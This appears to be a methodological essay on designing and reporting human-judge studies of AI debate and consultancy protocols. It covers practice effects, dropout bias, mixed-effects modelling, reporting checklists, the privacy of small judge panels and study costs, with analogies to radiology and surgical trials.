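Oversight researchers can use this approach without AUC. When the outcome is a right or wrong decision, they can instead fit a mixed-effects model with terms for judges, questions and their interactions with the protocol. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a recent reader study, used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for AUC and mixed-effects models for accuracy.

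Full crossing is harder to copy in oversight studies. A radiologist may forget one scan among hundreds within a month, but a judge who has read a debate about a story could remember the decisive quotation when she sees the same question in a consultancy. Using different questions for each protocol avoids this but makes the estimates much less precise. In the MRI example, using different patients for each condition would raise the standard error from 0.021 to 0.031 with the same number of readings. A Latin square, as in the persuasive-debater study, is a better compromise because no judge sees the same question twice.

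Reader studies also offer a good model for describing experience. *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound* lists each reader's years in breast imaging and years with the specific technique:

| Reader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in breast imaging | 7 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Years with 3D ultrasound | 5 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

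Reader 8 had 20 years in the field but was new to the technique. The equivalent in an oversight study would be someone who had judged 100 debates but never a consultancy.

The findings about who benefits from AI transfer much less well. Radiologists are licensed experts who can make a diagnosis alone, and in Martin's data they agreed with the specialists about 90% of the time before seeing any AI prediction. Oversight judges are, by design, less informed than the experts they hear from, and many start near 50%. Radiologists can also check an AI's suggestion against their own reading of the scan, and the AI tools in these studies, unlike a dishonest consultant, were not trying to mislead them.

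Licensing also gives radiology researchers a ready-made target population. Oversight judges have no licensed profession, so each study has to define its own.

Years of practice before a study also don't measure how readers change during it. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether radiologists became better at using the AI as they read more cases, because the design randomized the order of conditions to cancel out such changes. An oversight team deciding how long to train its judges would want to measure that change over successive sessions.

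## Putting experience into the model

To measure how judges change over successive sessions, researchers have to record how many sessions each judge had completed before each new one and include that number in the model. Studies of people working with AI seldom look at learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 tasks (the median), with no practice tasks and no feedback about the right answers. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from task to task. The other seven averaged over all tasks, which hides any such change.

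### Building the model

The full model adds two practice terms to the kind of mixed-effects model used in earlier sections:

log-odds of a right answer = intercept
+ debate effect (debates only)
+ practice slope × log(1 + sessions completed)
+ interaction × log(1 + sessions completed) (debates only)
+ judge deviation + judge-by-protocol deviation + question deviation

| Term | What it answers | Data it needs |
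|---|---|---|
| Intercept | How accurate is a typical judge in her first session, if it is a consultancy? | Consultancies judged by beginners |
| Debate effect | How much better would she do if it were a debate? | Debates judged by beginners |
| Practice slope | How much do judges improve at consultancy? | The order of each judge's sessions |
| Interaction | Does practice help more in debates? | Novices and veterans under both protocols |
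| Judge deviation | How much do judges differ in general skill? | Several sessions from each of many judges |
| Judge-by-protocol deviation | How much do judges differ in which protocol suits them? | Several sessions per judge under each protocol |
| Question deviation | How much do questions differ in difficulty? | Questions that several judges answer |

The practice term uses the natural logarithm because people usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. It is zero for a judge's first session, and each doubling of (1 + sessions completed) adds the same amount. A straight line would soon predict implausibly high accuracy. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) estimates that students gain 0.066 log-odds per practice attempt. If a judge gained that much per session, one who starts at 71% would reach 98% after 50 sessions. A logarithmic slope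 of 0.25 gives about the same gain in log-odds over the first ten sessions (0.60 against 0.66) but a much smaller one over 50 (0.98 against 3.30).

The logarithm never levels off, so researchers shouldn't use it to predict accuracy far beyond the longest record in their data. *Accounting for retest effects in cognitive testing* fits a curve with a separate learning rate and ceiling for each person, but this takes many repeated tests per person.

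Education researchers have used similar models for years. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* describes one of them, the Additive Factors Model, as item response theory with a growth term.

When the model includes the interaction, the debate effect is the gap for a judge with no earlier sessions, not the average gap. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, includes the same kind of interaction and therefore compares its conditions at the average session number.

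### Predicted accuracy for novices and veterans

Suppose the intercept is 0.9, the debate effect 0.5, the practice slope 0.25 and the interaction zero. Novices here have completed no sessions and veterans have completed 50. A novice's log-odds are 0.9 in a consultancy and 1.4 in a debate. A veteran's are higher by 0.25 × log(51), or 0.98. For a typical judge and question, this gives:

| Sessions completed | Consultancy | Debate | Gap in log-odds | Gap in percentage points |
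|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 80% | 0.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 82% | 88% | 0.5 | 6 |
| 50 | 87% | 92% | 0.5 | 5 |

Across levels of experience, the gap in log-odds stays constant and the gap in percentage points halves, but debate prevents about a third of the mistakes at every level.

If veterans judged all the debates and novices all the consultancies, the raw gap would be about 20 points (92% against 71%), more than twice the true gap for either group. If the assignments were reversed, debate would look 7 points worse than consultancy. The model can't separate the effects of protocol and experience in either case, because each protocol would have judges of only one experience level. In the first case, it would need at least some debates judged by novices and some consultancies judged by veterans.

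An interaction of −0.13 would erase debate's advantage by the time a judge had completed 50 sessions, but few oversight studies could detect an interaction of that size. The New York study had 413 sessions and 19 judges. If those sessions were split evenly among the judges, the standard error would be about 0.15 for a common practice slope and 0.3 for the interaction, even if the protocols were well mixed. An 80% chance of detecting this interaction would require roughly 45 times as many sessions of the same kind.

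Surgeons face the same problem when they compare a new technique with an established one. Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, analysed a trial of rectal cancer surgery in which surgeons operated either by standard keyhole surgery or with a robot. The outcome was whether the surgeon had to switch to open surgery. Without experience in the model, the odds ratio was 0.61 in the robot's favour, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The researchers then added each surgeon's earlier operations and their interactions with the technique:

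| Surgeon's earlier robotic operations | Odds of switching, robot against keyhole | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.26 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

The robot made no difference for surgeons who had done 30 robotic operations and a large difference for those who had done 100. These figures are based on only 47 switches to open surgery, and the p-value for the interaction was 0.042. The researchers also chose the shape of the learning curves from the same data, which tends to make p-values too small.

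Corrigan, Brown and colleagues (2023) argue in *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* that trials should aim to estimate the effect at each level of experience, because the average effect depends on who operates.

### Improvement within a judge and differences between judges

The surgeons with 100 robotic operations may also have been more talented from the start than those with 30. Likewise, a study can measure accuracy after 50 sessions only in judges who stay for a 51st.

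Suppose half the judges are right 70% of the time and quit after five sessions, while the other half are right 90% of the time and complete 50. Nobody improves, so the correct practice slope is zero. But comparing the two groups gives a slope of about 0.67, because the better judges have more practice on average. Including a judge deviation only partly solves this, because a standard random effect assumes that a judge's skill is unrelated to how much she practised. The practice slope therefore still includes some of the difference between the groups.

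Byrnes and Dee (2025), in *Causal Inference With Observational Data and Unobserved Confounding Variables*, measured this kind of bias by simulating snail numbers at several coastal sites, where warmer sites also differed in ways the analyst had not measured. The true effect of temperature was 1. Ordinary regression gave an average estimate of 0.23, and a random effect for each site raised it only to 0.64. Adding each site's average temperature as a predictor brought it to 0.985.

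For judges, the same remedy splits the practice term in two:

within-judge slope × (practice term − judge's average practice term)
+ between-judge slope × judge's average practice term

The within-judge slope measures whether the same person gets better with practice. The between-judge slope mixes practice with all the other differences between people who judge a lot and people who judge little. Researchers can also keep the original practice term and add the judge's average. *Understanding and misunderstanding group mean centering* points out that this gives the same within-judge slope. The interaction between practice and protocol needs the same split.

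*Beyond Reflection* (2026) used this method on text-based counselling. Sessions tended to go better when counsellors affirmed their clients more, perhaps because good counsellors affirm more. But the association also held within individual counsellors, whose sessions tended to go better when they affirmed clients more than usual. Fixed differences between counsellors therefore can't fully explain it, though clients may have received more affirmation when they were already doing well.

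Judge fixed effects give each judge her own intercept, so the practice slope comes entirely from comparing her with herself. *Random-Effects, Fixed-Effects and the within-between Specification for Clustered Data* notes that fixed effects reduce precision and make it impossible to study group characteristics, which here would include a judge's debating background.

When answers are scored right or wrong and each judge has few sessions, ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for each judge exaggerates the effects. With two sessions per judge, it roughly doubles them. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by modeling which sessions a judge got right, given how many she got right. Judges who were always right or always wrong therefore do not affect the estimates.

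### Judges who leave after bad luck

Judge averages and fixed effects account for lasting differences in skill, but they can increase bias when people quit because of bad luck. In the earlier example, where everyone is right 80% of the time and those with a poor start leave, the accuracy of the judges who stay falls from 89% to 80%, so a within-judge comparison would show a false decline in skill.

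The ordinary random-effects model handles this case correctly, as long as it includes the early sessions of everyone who left. It can attribute a poor start partly to luck, whereas a model with judge averages also uses the fact that the judge later quit.

No single version of the model therefore protects against both kinds of dropout. Researchers can fit the model with and without judge averages and, if the practice slopes differ, look into why judges left. It is better to prevent dropout by agreeing on the number of sessions in advance and paying a bonus for finishing.

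Another useful check is to refit the model to each judge's first ten sessions, which makes the records closer in length. When Lee and colleagues did this with students' practice records, the median learning rate across 20 datasets rose from 0.088 to 0.126 log-odds per attempt. Their model was a straight line, which is steeper when fitted only to early practice. Long records had also dominated the original fits. In one dataset, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of the attempts. A few judges with hundreds of sessions could also dominate an estimate of learning.

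### Practice that rises with the calendar

If all the judges start in the same week and work at the same pace, they reach their thirtieth session at about the same time. The effect of harder questions or a new AI model introduced that week would then look like an effect of practice. The New York study had a version of this problem because consultancy came last.

*Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025), a test of artificial vision, found that the difference between methods shifted by 0.18 log-odds for every ten trials within a single sitting. Everyone had seen the images in the same order, so the shift could have occurred because the later images suited one method better. The researchers therefore did not interpret it as learning or fatigue.

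A group can also learn together. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, a paper on surgical trials, distinguishes a surgeon's learning curve from that of the surgical community, which refines a technique over time. In New York, a judge who joined after the feedback meetings began could have learned, on her first day, tricks that nobody knew in February.

Randomising when judges start addresses both problems. Suppose a randomly chosen half of the panel starts in January and the other half in March. In March, newcomers and judges with two months' practice can work on the same questions with the same AI experts, so any difference between the groups comes from experience or dropout. A term for each month can account for changes that affect everyone.

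This design works best when the researchers compare different judges. Each judge's practice still increases with calendar time, so adding judge fixed effects would lose most of the benefit of the random start dates. They would also be unnecessary, because random assignment makes the two groups equally skilled on average.

Researchers should also randomise the order of questions and protocols within each judge's sessions, as in the persuasive-debater study. *Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery* reports a trial of cleft palate repair that trained surgeons beforehand and balanced the treatments across each surgeon's patients. Of the 26 surgeons, the two who were new to the technique got faster until they had done about 30 operations, but the complication rate stayed stable. Oversight researchers who record only speed could likewise mistake faster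 judging for better judging.

In a small study, checking for order effects afterwards is a poor substitute for including them in the model. *ParallelPilot* (2026) compared 16 people's first and second sessions supervising AI coding agents and found no significant difference on five subjective measures. The largest difference was 0.29 standard deviations, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.8, so a substantial improvement remains possible.

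### Which sessions count as practice

For a judge who has completed 50 debates, the example predicts 87% accuracy in her first consultancy if practice carries over fully between protocols, and 71% if it doesn't carry over at all. Separate counts let the data decide:

same-protocol slope × log(1 + earlier sessions under this protocol)
+ carry-over slope × log(1 + earlier sessions under the other protocol)

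Corrigan and colleagues kept separate counts for robotic and keyhole operations and found no sign that keyhole experience improved results with the robot. But every surgeon in the trial had already done at least ten operations of each kind, so the trial couldn't show how much keyhole experience helps a complete beginner with the robot.

When judges alternate between debate and consultancy, their session counts for the two protocols rise together, so the model can't estimate the effect of each separately. Randomly assigning some judges to start with 10 or 20 sessions under one protocol would solve this.

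It may also be worth counting sessions with and without feedback separately. Judges in the New York study were always told the right answer, while the panel of 21 in the persuasive-debater study was no longer told it after the first week. Berger and colleagues found indirect evidence that feedback matters. In studies where the AI explained its advice, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when they got no feedback (by 0.31 standard deviations), and apparently better when they did (by 0.30). None of the 74 studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

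A judge's experience includes sessions from before the main test. The average member of the panel of 21 had completed 160 sessions before the test and did about 45 more during it. With a slope of 0.25, those 45 sessions would add only 0.06 log-odds, less than one percentage point at 88% accuracy. Starting the count at zero would raise the predicted gain to 0.96 log-odds. Finding no improvement during that test would therefore be almost no evidence of how much a beginner could learn.

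### Too few judges to estimate the variances

With few judges, the software may estimate the variance between them as exactly zero, which is called a singular fit. Recchia and colleagues got a singular fit with the random effect for topic, and Lee and colleagues got one in 4 of their 26 datasets, where either a variance reached zero or a correlation reached its limit. A zero usually means the data are too sparse to measure the variation, not that the judges are all alike.

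Accepting an estimate of zero for the judge-by-protocol variance can make the debate effect look much too certain, because the model then leaves out differences in which protocol suits each judge.

An informative prior can prevent this. In a Bayesian analysis, researchers state before seeing the data which values of the standard deviation are plausible, and the model combines this with the data. Earlier estimates of 0.29 and 0.45 for the spread between people suggest a prior shaped like the right half of a bell curve with a scale of 0.5, which gives a 95% chance that the standard deviation is below 1. The researchers should then repeat the analysis with a scale of 1. If the conclusion changes, it depends heavily on the prior and the study needs more judges.

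With only three judges, researchers can follow Hillis and Schartz's advice and use judge fixed effects for both general skill and the protocol gap.

The model could also include a separate practice slope for each judge, but a typical study has far too little data to estimate these slopes. Even after 50 sessions, the standard error of one judge's slope would be nearly 0.5, about twice the slope in the example. A team that used these estimates to pick its fastest learners would mostly pick judges whose estimates were high by chance. However, a model without individual slopes treats all judges as improving at the same rate, and so overstates the precision of the average slope. Resampling whole judges, as in the cluster bootstrap, gives a more realistic interval if the panel is large enough.

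### Measuring change directly: a study with logic puzzles

Researchers can test people before and after a period of work instead of assuming a learning curve. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, did this with 124 people who solved logic puzzles. In each puzzle, participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They saw the solution afterwards, so everyone had a chance to learn.

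In Phase 1, participants worked without AI for 8 minutes or until they had completed at least four puzzles. In Phase 2, which lasted 20 minutes, the researchers randomly assigned them to have no AI, AI help that deducted 0.1 points per request, or AI help that deducted 0.18 points per request. Each request revealed the correct position of one object, and each solved puzzle earned one point. Phase 3 repeated Phase 1 with new puzzles, again without AI.

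The model treats a person's accuracy and speed as two imperfect measures of one ability:

accuracy = average accuracy + ability + noise
log of response time = average log time − ability + noise

It then links ability in Phase 3 to ability in Phase 1:

later ability = starting ability + change
change = α₀ + α₁ × starting ability + α₂ × solo share + individual deviation

Solo share is the fraction of a person's Phase 2 solving time that came before they asked for help. Anyone who never asked has a solo share of 1. Wu and colleagues standardised their measures before fitting the model, so the coefficients are roughly in standard deviations.

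| Coefficient | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average change (α₀) | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.85 |
| Starting ability (α₁) | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| Solo share (α₂) | 0.125 | 0.002 to 0.246 |

In about half an hour, the 75 people who never used AI improved from 2.0 to 3.9 correctly placed objects per minute. By the model's estimates, someone who started one unit below average gained 1.2 units, while someone who started one unit above average gained only 0.14.

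That contrast may be too large. The model fixes the spread of starting ability at 1, about the same as the spread of the standardised scores, so it attributes little of the variation in Phase 1 scores to luck. People who were lucky in Phase 1 would lose that advantage in Phase 3, and the model could wrongly attribute this to able people learning less. The model also predicted more variation in Phase 1 response times than the researchers observed, which fits this explanation. Estimating the spread of starting ability from the data would be safer.

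The finding about solo share is weaker. When Wu and colleagues added the randomised conditions to the model, the coefficient fell slightly to 0.114 and its interval included zero. People also chose how long to work alone, so motivation could explain both their effort and their improvement. The number of help requests was not associated with learning once the model included starting ability.

Random assignment gives a cleaner test of AI access, but the result is uncertain. Participants gained 1.95 correct objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI help and 1.32 with cheap AI help. The difference between no AI and cheap AI help had a one-sided p-value just under 0.10, or about 0.2 in a two-sided test.

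#### A version for judges

An oversight team could keep this design and replace the puzzles with saved debates. Each judge would decide one set before her main sessions and another afterwards, with chance determining which set came first. A model with one outcome per debate could account for question difficulty, which Wu and colleagues' averages for each phase could not:

before: log-odds of a right answer = starting ability − difficulty
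after: log-odds of a right answer = starting ability + change − difficulty

With 20 saved debates each time and 80% accuracy, the standard error of one judge's change would be about 0.8 log-odds, too large to tell which judges had improved. If judges improved by similar amounts, the average change across 40 judges would have a standard error of about 0.13, small enough to detect the gain of 0.6 that the earlier example predicts after ten sessions.

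The judges should not see the right answers to the saved debates, because feedback would turn the test into more training. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) also recommends tests without feedback because a judge's ability can change both during a sitting and between sittings, for example if she forgets a technique or learns a new one from a colleague. Testing her at the beginning and end of a sitting, and varying the gaps between sittings, helps researchers tell these changes apart.

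Some models let a judge's ability change by a small random amount from one period to the next, without assuming that it rises. Political scientists have used one to track the views of US Supreme Court justices. Such a model could show fatigue or a sudden improvement that a smooth practice curve would miss, but it needs many sessions from each judge in every period.

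## What the studies reported and what a results section should show

Fitting most of these models requires details that oversight papers seldom report, such as how many sessions each judge completed and in what order. The table compares five studies that used human judges.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Carro and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
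|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 19 | 21 | 68 for consultancy, 51 of them for debate | 507, including 92 for debate and 80 for consultancy | 369 |
| Sessions per judge | Not reported; 22 on average if all 19 judged | 47 offered, 45 completed on average | Average 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates; range not reported | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier practice | Pilots; amount per judge not reported | About 160 sessions on average | Not reported for consultancy; debates came after the consultancies | None in the main text | One practice debate |
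| Feedback | Right answer after every session, leaderboard, group meetings | Right answers in the training week only | Not reported | None in the main text | Right answer after the practice debate |
| Selection | University debate team, research team, one other student | Agreement with other judges, quality of explanations | Beliefs and quality of answers, then reasoning for the debates | First language, approval rate, balance of beliefs | Fluency, approval rate, reading speed, story check |
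| Balance across protocols | Uneven; consultancy started four months late | Nearly equal for each judge | All consultancies first | Different judges for each protocol | Debate only |
| Judge in the analysis | Random effects in a robustness check | Accuracy plotted for each judge; test not named | Random effect in the models of prior belief | One judge per judgment; tests grouped by room for deliberation | One verdict each |
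| Results by judge | Top two and top half only | Plot of all 21 | Not reported | One judgment each | One verdict each |
| Released data | Code and dataset | Code and debates | Code and data | Code and data | Code and de-identified responses |

The New York study and the persuasive-debater study gathered a lot of information about a few practised people, while Carro et al. and Liu et al. gathered very little about each of several hundred newcomers. The COVID-19 study falls in between.

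For estimating average accuracy, the two kinds of study differ less in effective sample size than in number of judges. The 21 judges in the persuasive-debater study completed about 476 debates in the test, or about 23 each. If each judge's sessions were as weakly correlated as the New York model implies for human debate (0.024), those debates would be equivalent to about 310 independent sessions, not far below Liu and colleagues' 369. At the correlation the model implies for AI debate (0.12), they would be equivalent to only about 130.

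Only the three studies with repeated sessions could have tracked judges' progress, and none of them reports accuracy by number of completed sessions among its main results. Some differences in judges' starting experience are also hard to see. The paper's authors served as participants in the first New York pilot, so some of the researchers on the panel probably began the main study with practice that the students lacked.

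### What existing guidance asks about participants

Incomplete reporting of human judgments is common across AI research. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) checked computational linguistics papers that used people (annotators) to evaluate AI-written text against 20 reporting criteria. Papers most often met 7 of the 20. Of the papers checked, 23% did not report the number of annotators, and 15% did not report the sample size. Most gave incomplete information, or none, about who the annotators were.

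Where papers do describe annotators, the categories often don't fit oversight judges. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a dataset-quality rubric that records whether the annotators were experts or non-experts and whether there was one or several. It defines an expert as a subject-matter expert or someone from the task's target demographic. Oversight judges lack subject expertise by design, so a panel whose judges have each completed 200 sessions and a panel whose judges have completed none could both be "Multiple Human Non-Experts". A panel of ordinary users could also count as experts if the system was meant for them.

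*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an assessment of papers from 2018 to 2025, has a more useful rule. It codes work by two groups of annotators as two experiments, even if both groups did the same task. An oversight paper that followed this rule would separately describe its trial recruits, main panel and any returning judges.

The US guidance on radiology software comes closest to what oversight studies need, because it asks for readers' experience and details of their training. For oversight judges, experience would mean the number of sessions rather than years in a profession.

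### Seven items to report

1. Sessions per judge under each protocol, with the median, the range and the largest judge's share. Readers need these to see how many people a result really depends on. In New York, two judges supplied 23% of the human debates, but readers can work this out only because the paper singles out those two for their perfect records.

2. Experience at the start and end of testing, in total and by protocol. The count should include training, pilots and earlier studies, and the paper should state which sessions came with feedback. Without the starting count, readers can't tell whether steady accuracy means that practice doesn't help or that the judges had already learned.

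3. Accuracy for novices and veterans under each protocol, with intervals that allow for repeated judgments by the same person. A company planning to train full-time judges needs the veterans' figures, while a website that asks passing users to judge needs the novices'.

4. Results by judge, ideally as a plot with one point per judge and the number of sessions beside it. Readers can then see whether debate helped most judges or only a few. Khan and colleagues plot accuracy for each judge, along with average confidence and the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the judge's stated probability and the outcome. Leave-one-judge-out results belong here too.

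5. The target population. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* acknowledges that its judges, English speakers in the US, were not representative of the country's population. That is helpful, but a paper should also name the people to whom its figure *does* apply.

6. Exclusions and dropout, by protocol, with the accuracy of the excluded sessions where possible. The COVID-19 researchers removed incomplete and abnormally quick sessions, leaving 448 under each protocol, but don't report how many they removed. If they had removed 50 debates that judges got right half the time, accuracy before filtering would have been 68% instead of 70%.

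7. Anonymous judge codes and session order in the released data. The code should stay the same from training to the final test, or outsiders can't tell a newcomer from someone with months of practice.

Exclusion rules need particular care when they depend on something that happens after the session starts. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed a check on the story after giving their verdict. Jargon or extra words in a debate might make people more likely to fail that check, so the remaining judges could differ between versions of the debate. The study excluded only 31 of 400 people, including those who read too fast, but a count for each version would let readers see whether exclusions differed.

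### A model table

The numbers in this example are invented. Thirty judges agreed to complete 40 sessions each. Every block of ten sessions contained five debates and five consultancies in random order. Ten judges left after their first ten sessions. Nobody had judged before, and nobody saw the right answers. The researchers decided in advance to count judges as novices until they had completed 20 sessions.

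| Invented results | Debate | Consultancy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 450 | 450 | |
| Sessions per judge, median and range | 20 (5 to 20) | 20 (5 to 20) | |
| Largest judge's share | 4.4% | 4.4% | |
| Accuracy, sessions weighted equally | 79% (74 to 83) | 71% (66 to 76) | 8 (2 to 14) |
| Accuracy, judges weighted equally | 74% (68 to 80) | 68% (62 to 74) | 6 (−1 to 13) |
| All 30 judges as novices | 74% (68 to 80) | 68% (62 to 74) | 6 (−2 to 14) |
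| The 20 who stayed, as novices | 78% (72 to 84) | 70% (63 to 77) | 8 (−1 to 17) |
| The same 20, as veterans | 84% (78 to 90) | 74% (67 to 81) | 10 (2 to 18) |

The brackets after accuracies and gaps show 95% intervals. For simplicity, these assume that sessions by the same judge have a correlation of 0.024 and that differences in judges' general skill cancel out of the gaps. A real study should calculate its intervals from its own data, for example by resampling whole judges.

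A paper that printed only the first accuracy row would report 79% for debate. That fairly describes the sessions in the study, but the average judge who signed up scored 74%, because the judges who left were right only 60% of the time.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* found that 20% of the papers that reported details of their human evaluation did so only in an appendix. A table this short fits in the main text, next to the accuracy figures that depend on it.

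### Splitting novices from veterans

Researchers should choose the cut-off before they see the results. If practice has no effect and a team tries five cut-offs spaced evenly through the judges' records, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is about 17%. A team with no obvious cut-off can instead report every one it tried, as Carro and colleagues did when they split judges by pre-debate confidence at three thresholds. Less confident judges gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more than confident ones at each threshold, but no difference was significant. Carro and colleagues still present the difference as a finding in their heading, although they call the evidence inconclusive in the text below it.

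The cut-off should also have a reason, such as the length of training a future panel would get. A median split makes the groups equal in size, but the experience needed to count as a "veteran" then varies between studies.

Where possible, the comparison should use the same judges early and late. In the invented study, debate accuracy is 10 points higher for the veterans than for all the novices, but the 20 people who were in both groups improved by only 6 points. The other 4 points come from weaker judges leaving. The 6 points reflect practice only if later questions and experts were no easier than earlier ones.

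A continuous measure of experience is better than a split when the groups are small, because a split ignores differences within each group. If 40 sessions are split in half, a judge's first and twentieth sessions both count as novice, although she probably learned more between those two than between her twentieth and fortieth. If accuracy in log-odds follows the logarithmic practice curve from the previous section, this split keeps only about 55% of the information about practice. The split is still useful in a table because it is easy to read, but the test of whether practice matters should use the session count.

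### Significant among veterans, not significant among novices

For the 20 judges who stayed, the gap between debate and consultancy was 8 points when they were novices (p = 0.07) and 10 points when they were veterans (p = 0.01). Readers who saw only the p-values might conclude that debate helps veterans but not novices.

The right test compares the two gaps with each other. They differ by 2 points. Their standard errors are 4.4 and 4.0 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(4.4² + 4.0²), or about 6 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −10 to 14 points (p = 0.74), so the data are compatible with debate helping veterans much more, equally or much less.

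The COVID-19 study had the same problem with its two belief groups, as described earlier. Liu and colleagues' results show how easily it can arise with more groups. Their preregistered plan included a separate test of each type of slant:

| Type of slant | Shift towards the slanted side | p-value | p-value corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra words | 11.1 points | 0.052 | 0.21 |
| Tying everything to the opening facts | 9.2 points | 0.105 | 0.32 |
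| Jargon | 7.2 points | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A direct test found no evidence that the four effects differ (p = 0.956), so a sensible summary is the pooled shift of 8.6 points, which was significant. With a few more judges, the effect of extra words might have been the only one to reach significance on its own, and a careless reader would then have concluded that length sways people but fallacies don't.

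Each additional way of dividing the judges adds to this risk. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 40%. Most such comparisons are also unlikely to detect a real difference. When a study splits its sessions into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' gaps has about twice the standard error of the overall gap. Detecting a difference as large as the overall gap therefore takes about four times as many sessions as detecting the overall gap itself, and a difference half that size takes about 16 times as many.

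When planning their study, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people, 20 in each of ten groups, to test whether the effect of the protocol depended on prior belief. They assumed a fairly large effect, equivalent to shifting the groups' accuracies by about 12 points. With 20 people in a group, the margin of error on that group's accuracy is about 22 points.

A study should therefore name one main comparison between experience levels and report the others descriptively, with intervals but no claims of significance. Results for novices and veterans are worth reporting even when the intervals are wide, because later researchers can combine them across studies.

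### Privacy in small panels

Removing names does little to protect people in a small panel. The New York paper names the six researchers who judged and, in its acknowledgments, nine of the hired debaters. Only one participant was a master's student, so a column for background would let readers identify that person's whole record.

Colleagues could identify many of the others. The website revealed names after each session, so anyone who remembered judging or arguing against a colleague about a particular story could find that session in the data and use the colleague's code to look up all her mistakes. The leaderboard had already shown colleagues one another's average scores, but a public file would also show them to future employers.

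Researchers can reduce this risk without giving up the judge codes:

- Give the order of sessions and the week, but not the date and time.
- Leave out written comments, which can reveal their author.
- Report backgrounds only in categories that contain several people.
- Put transcripts in a separate file without judge codes, so that a remembered debate doesn't lead to a judge's record.

Each of these steps also removes information other researchers might want. Without a link to the transcripts, for example, nobody outside the team can study whether veterans ask better questions. A team can publish the safer version and share the full file with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. The consent form should explain both versions before the first session, because judges asked after they have finished may reasonably refuse.

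If even coded sessions would reveal too much, the team can list the judges in random order, without their backgrounds, and give each judge's number of sessions and right answers under each protocol. Readers could then leave out one judge at a time or weight judges equally, but they couldn't estimate the effect of practice, so the team would have to run that analysis itself and publish the code.

### What the extra reporting costs

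Most of the seven items take almost no extra work. A website that runs the sessions already has to track who is judging and when, and the rest is a table and a plot. Collecting data from both novices and veterans takes the most work.

Experienced judges cost the most. The persuasive-debater study used over a thousand hours of judges' time for 6,476 judgments, or at least nine minutes per judgment. At $35 an hour, the average judge's 160 sessions before the test cost more than $850, or about $18,000 for the panel of 21.

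Adding novices to such a study is much cheaper, at least for static protocols, where they can read saved transcripts. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a 15-minute session, plus $0.50 for a right answer. The COVID-19 team paid platform fees equal to a third of participants' pay for its screening survey. At those rates, 100 novices who each judge one debate would cost about $650. If 75% of them were right, the margin of error would be about 8.5 percentage points. Another 100 novices reading consultancies would give a first estimate of the gap between the two protocols for people with no practice.
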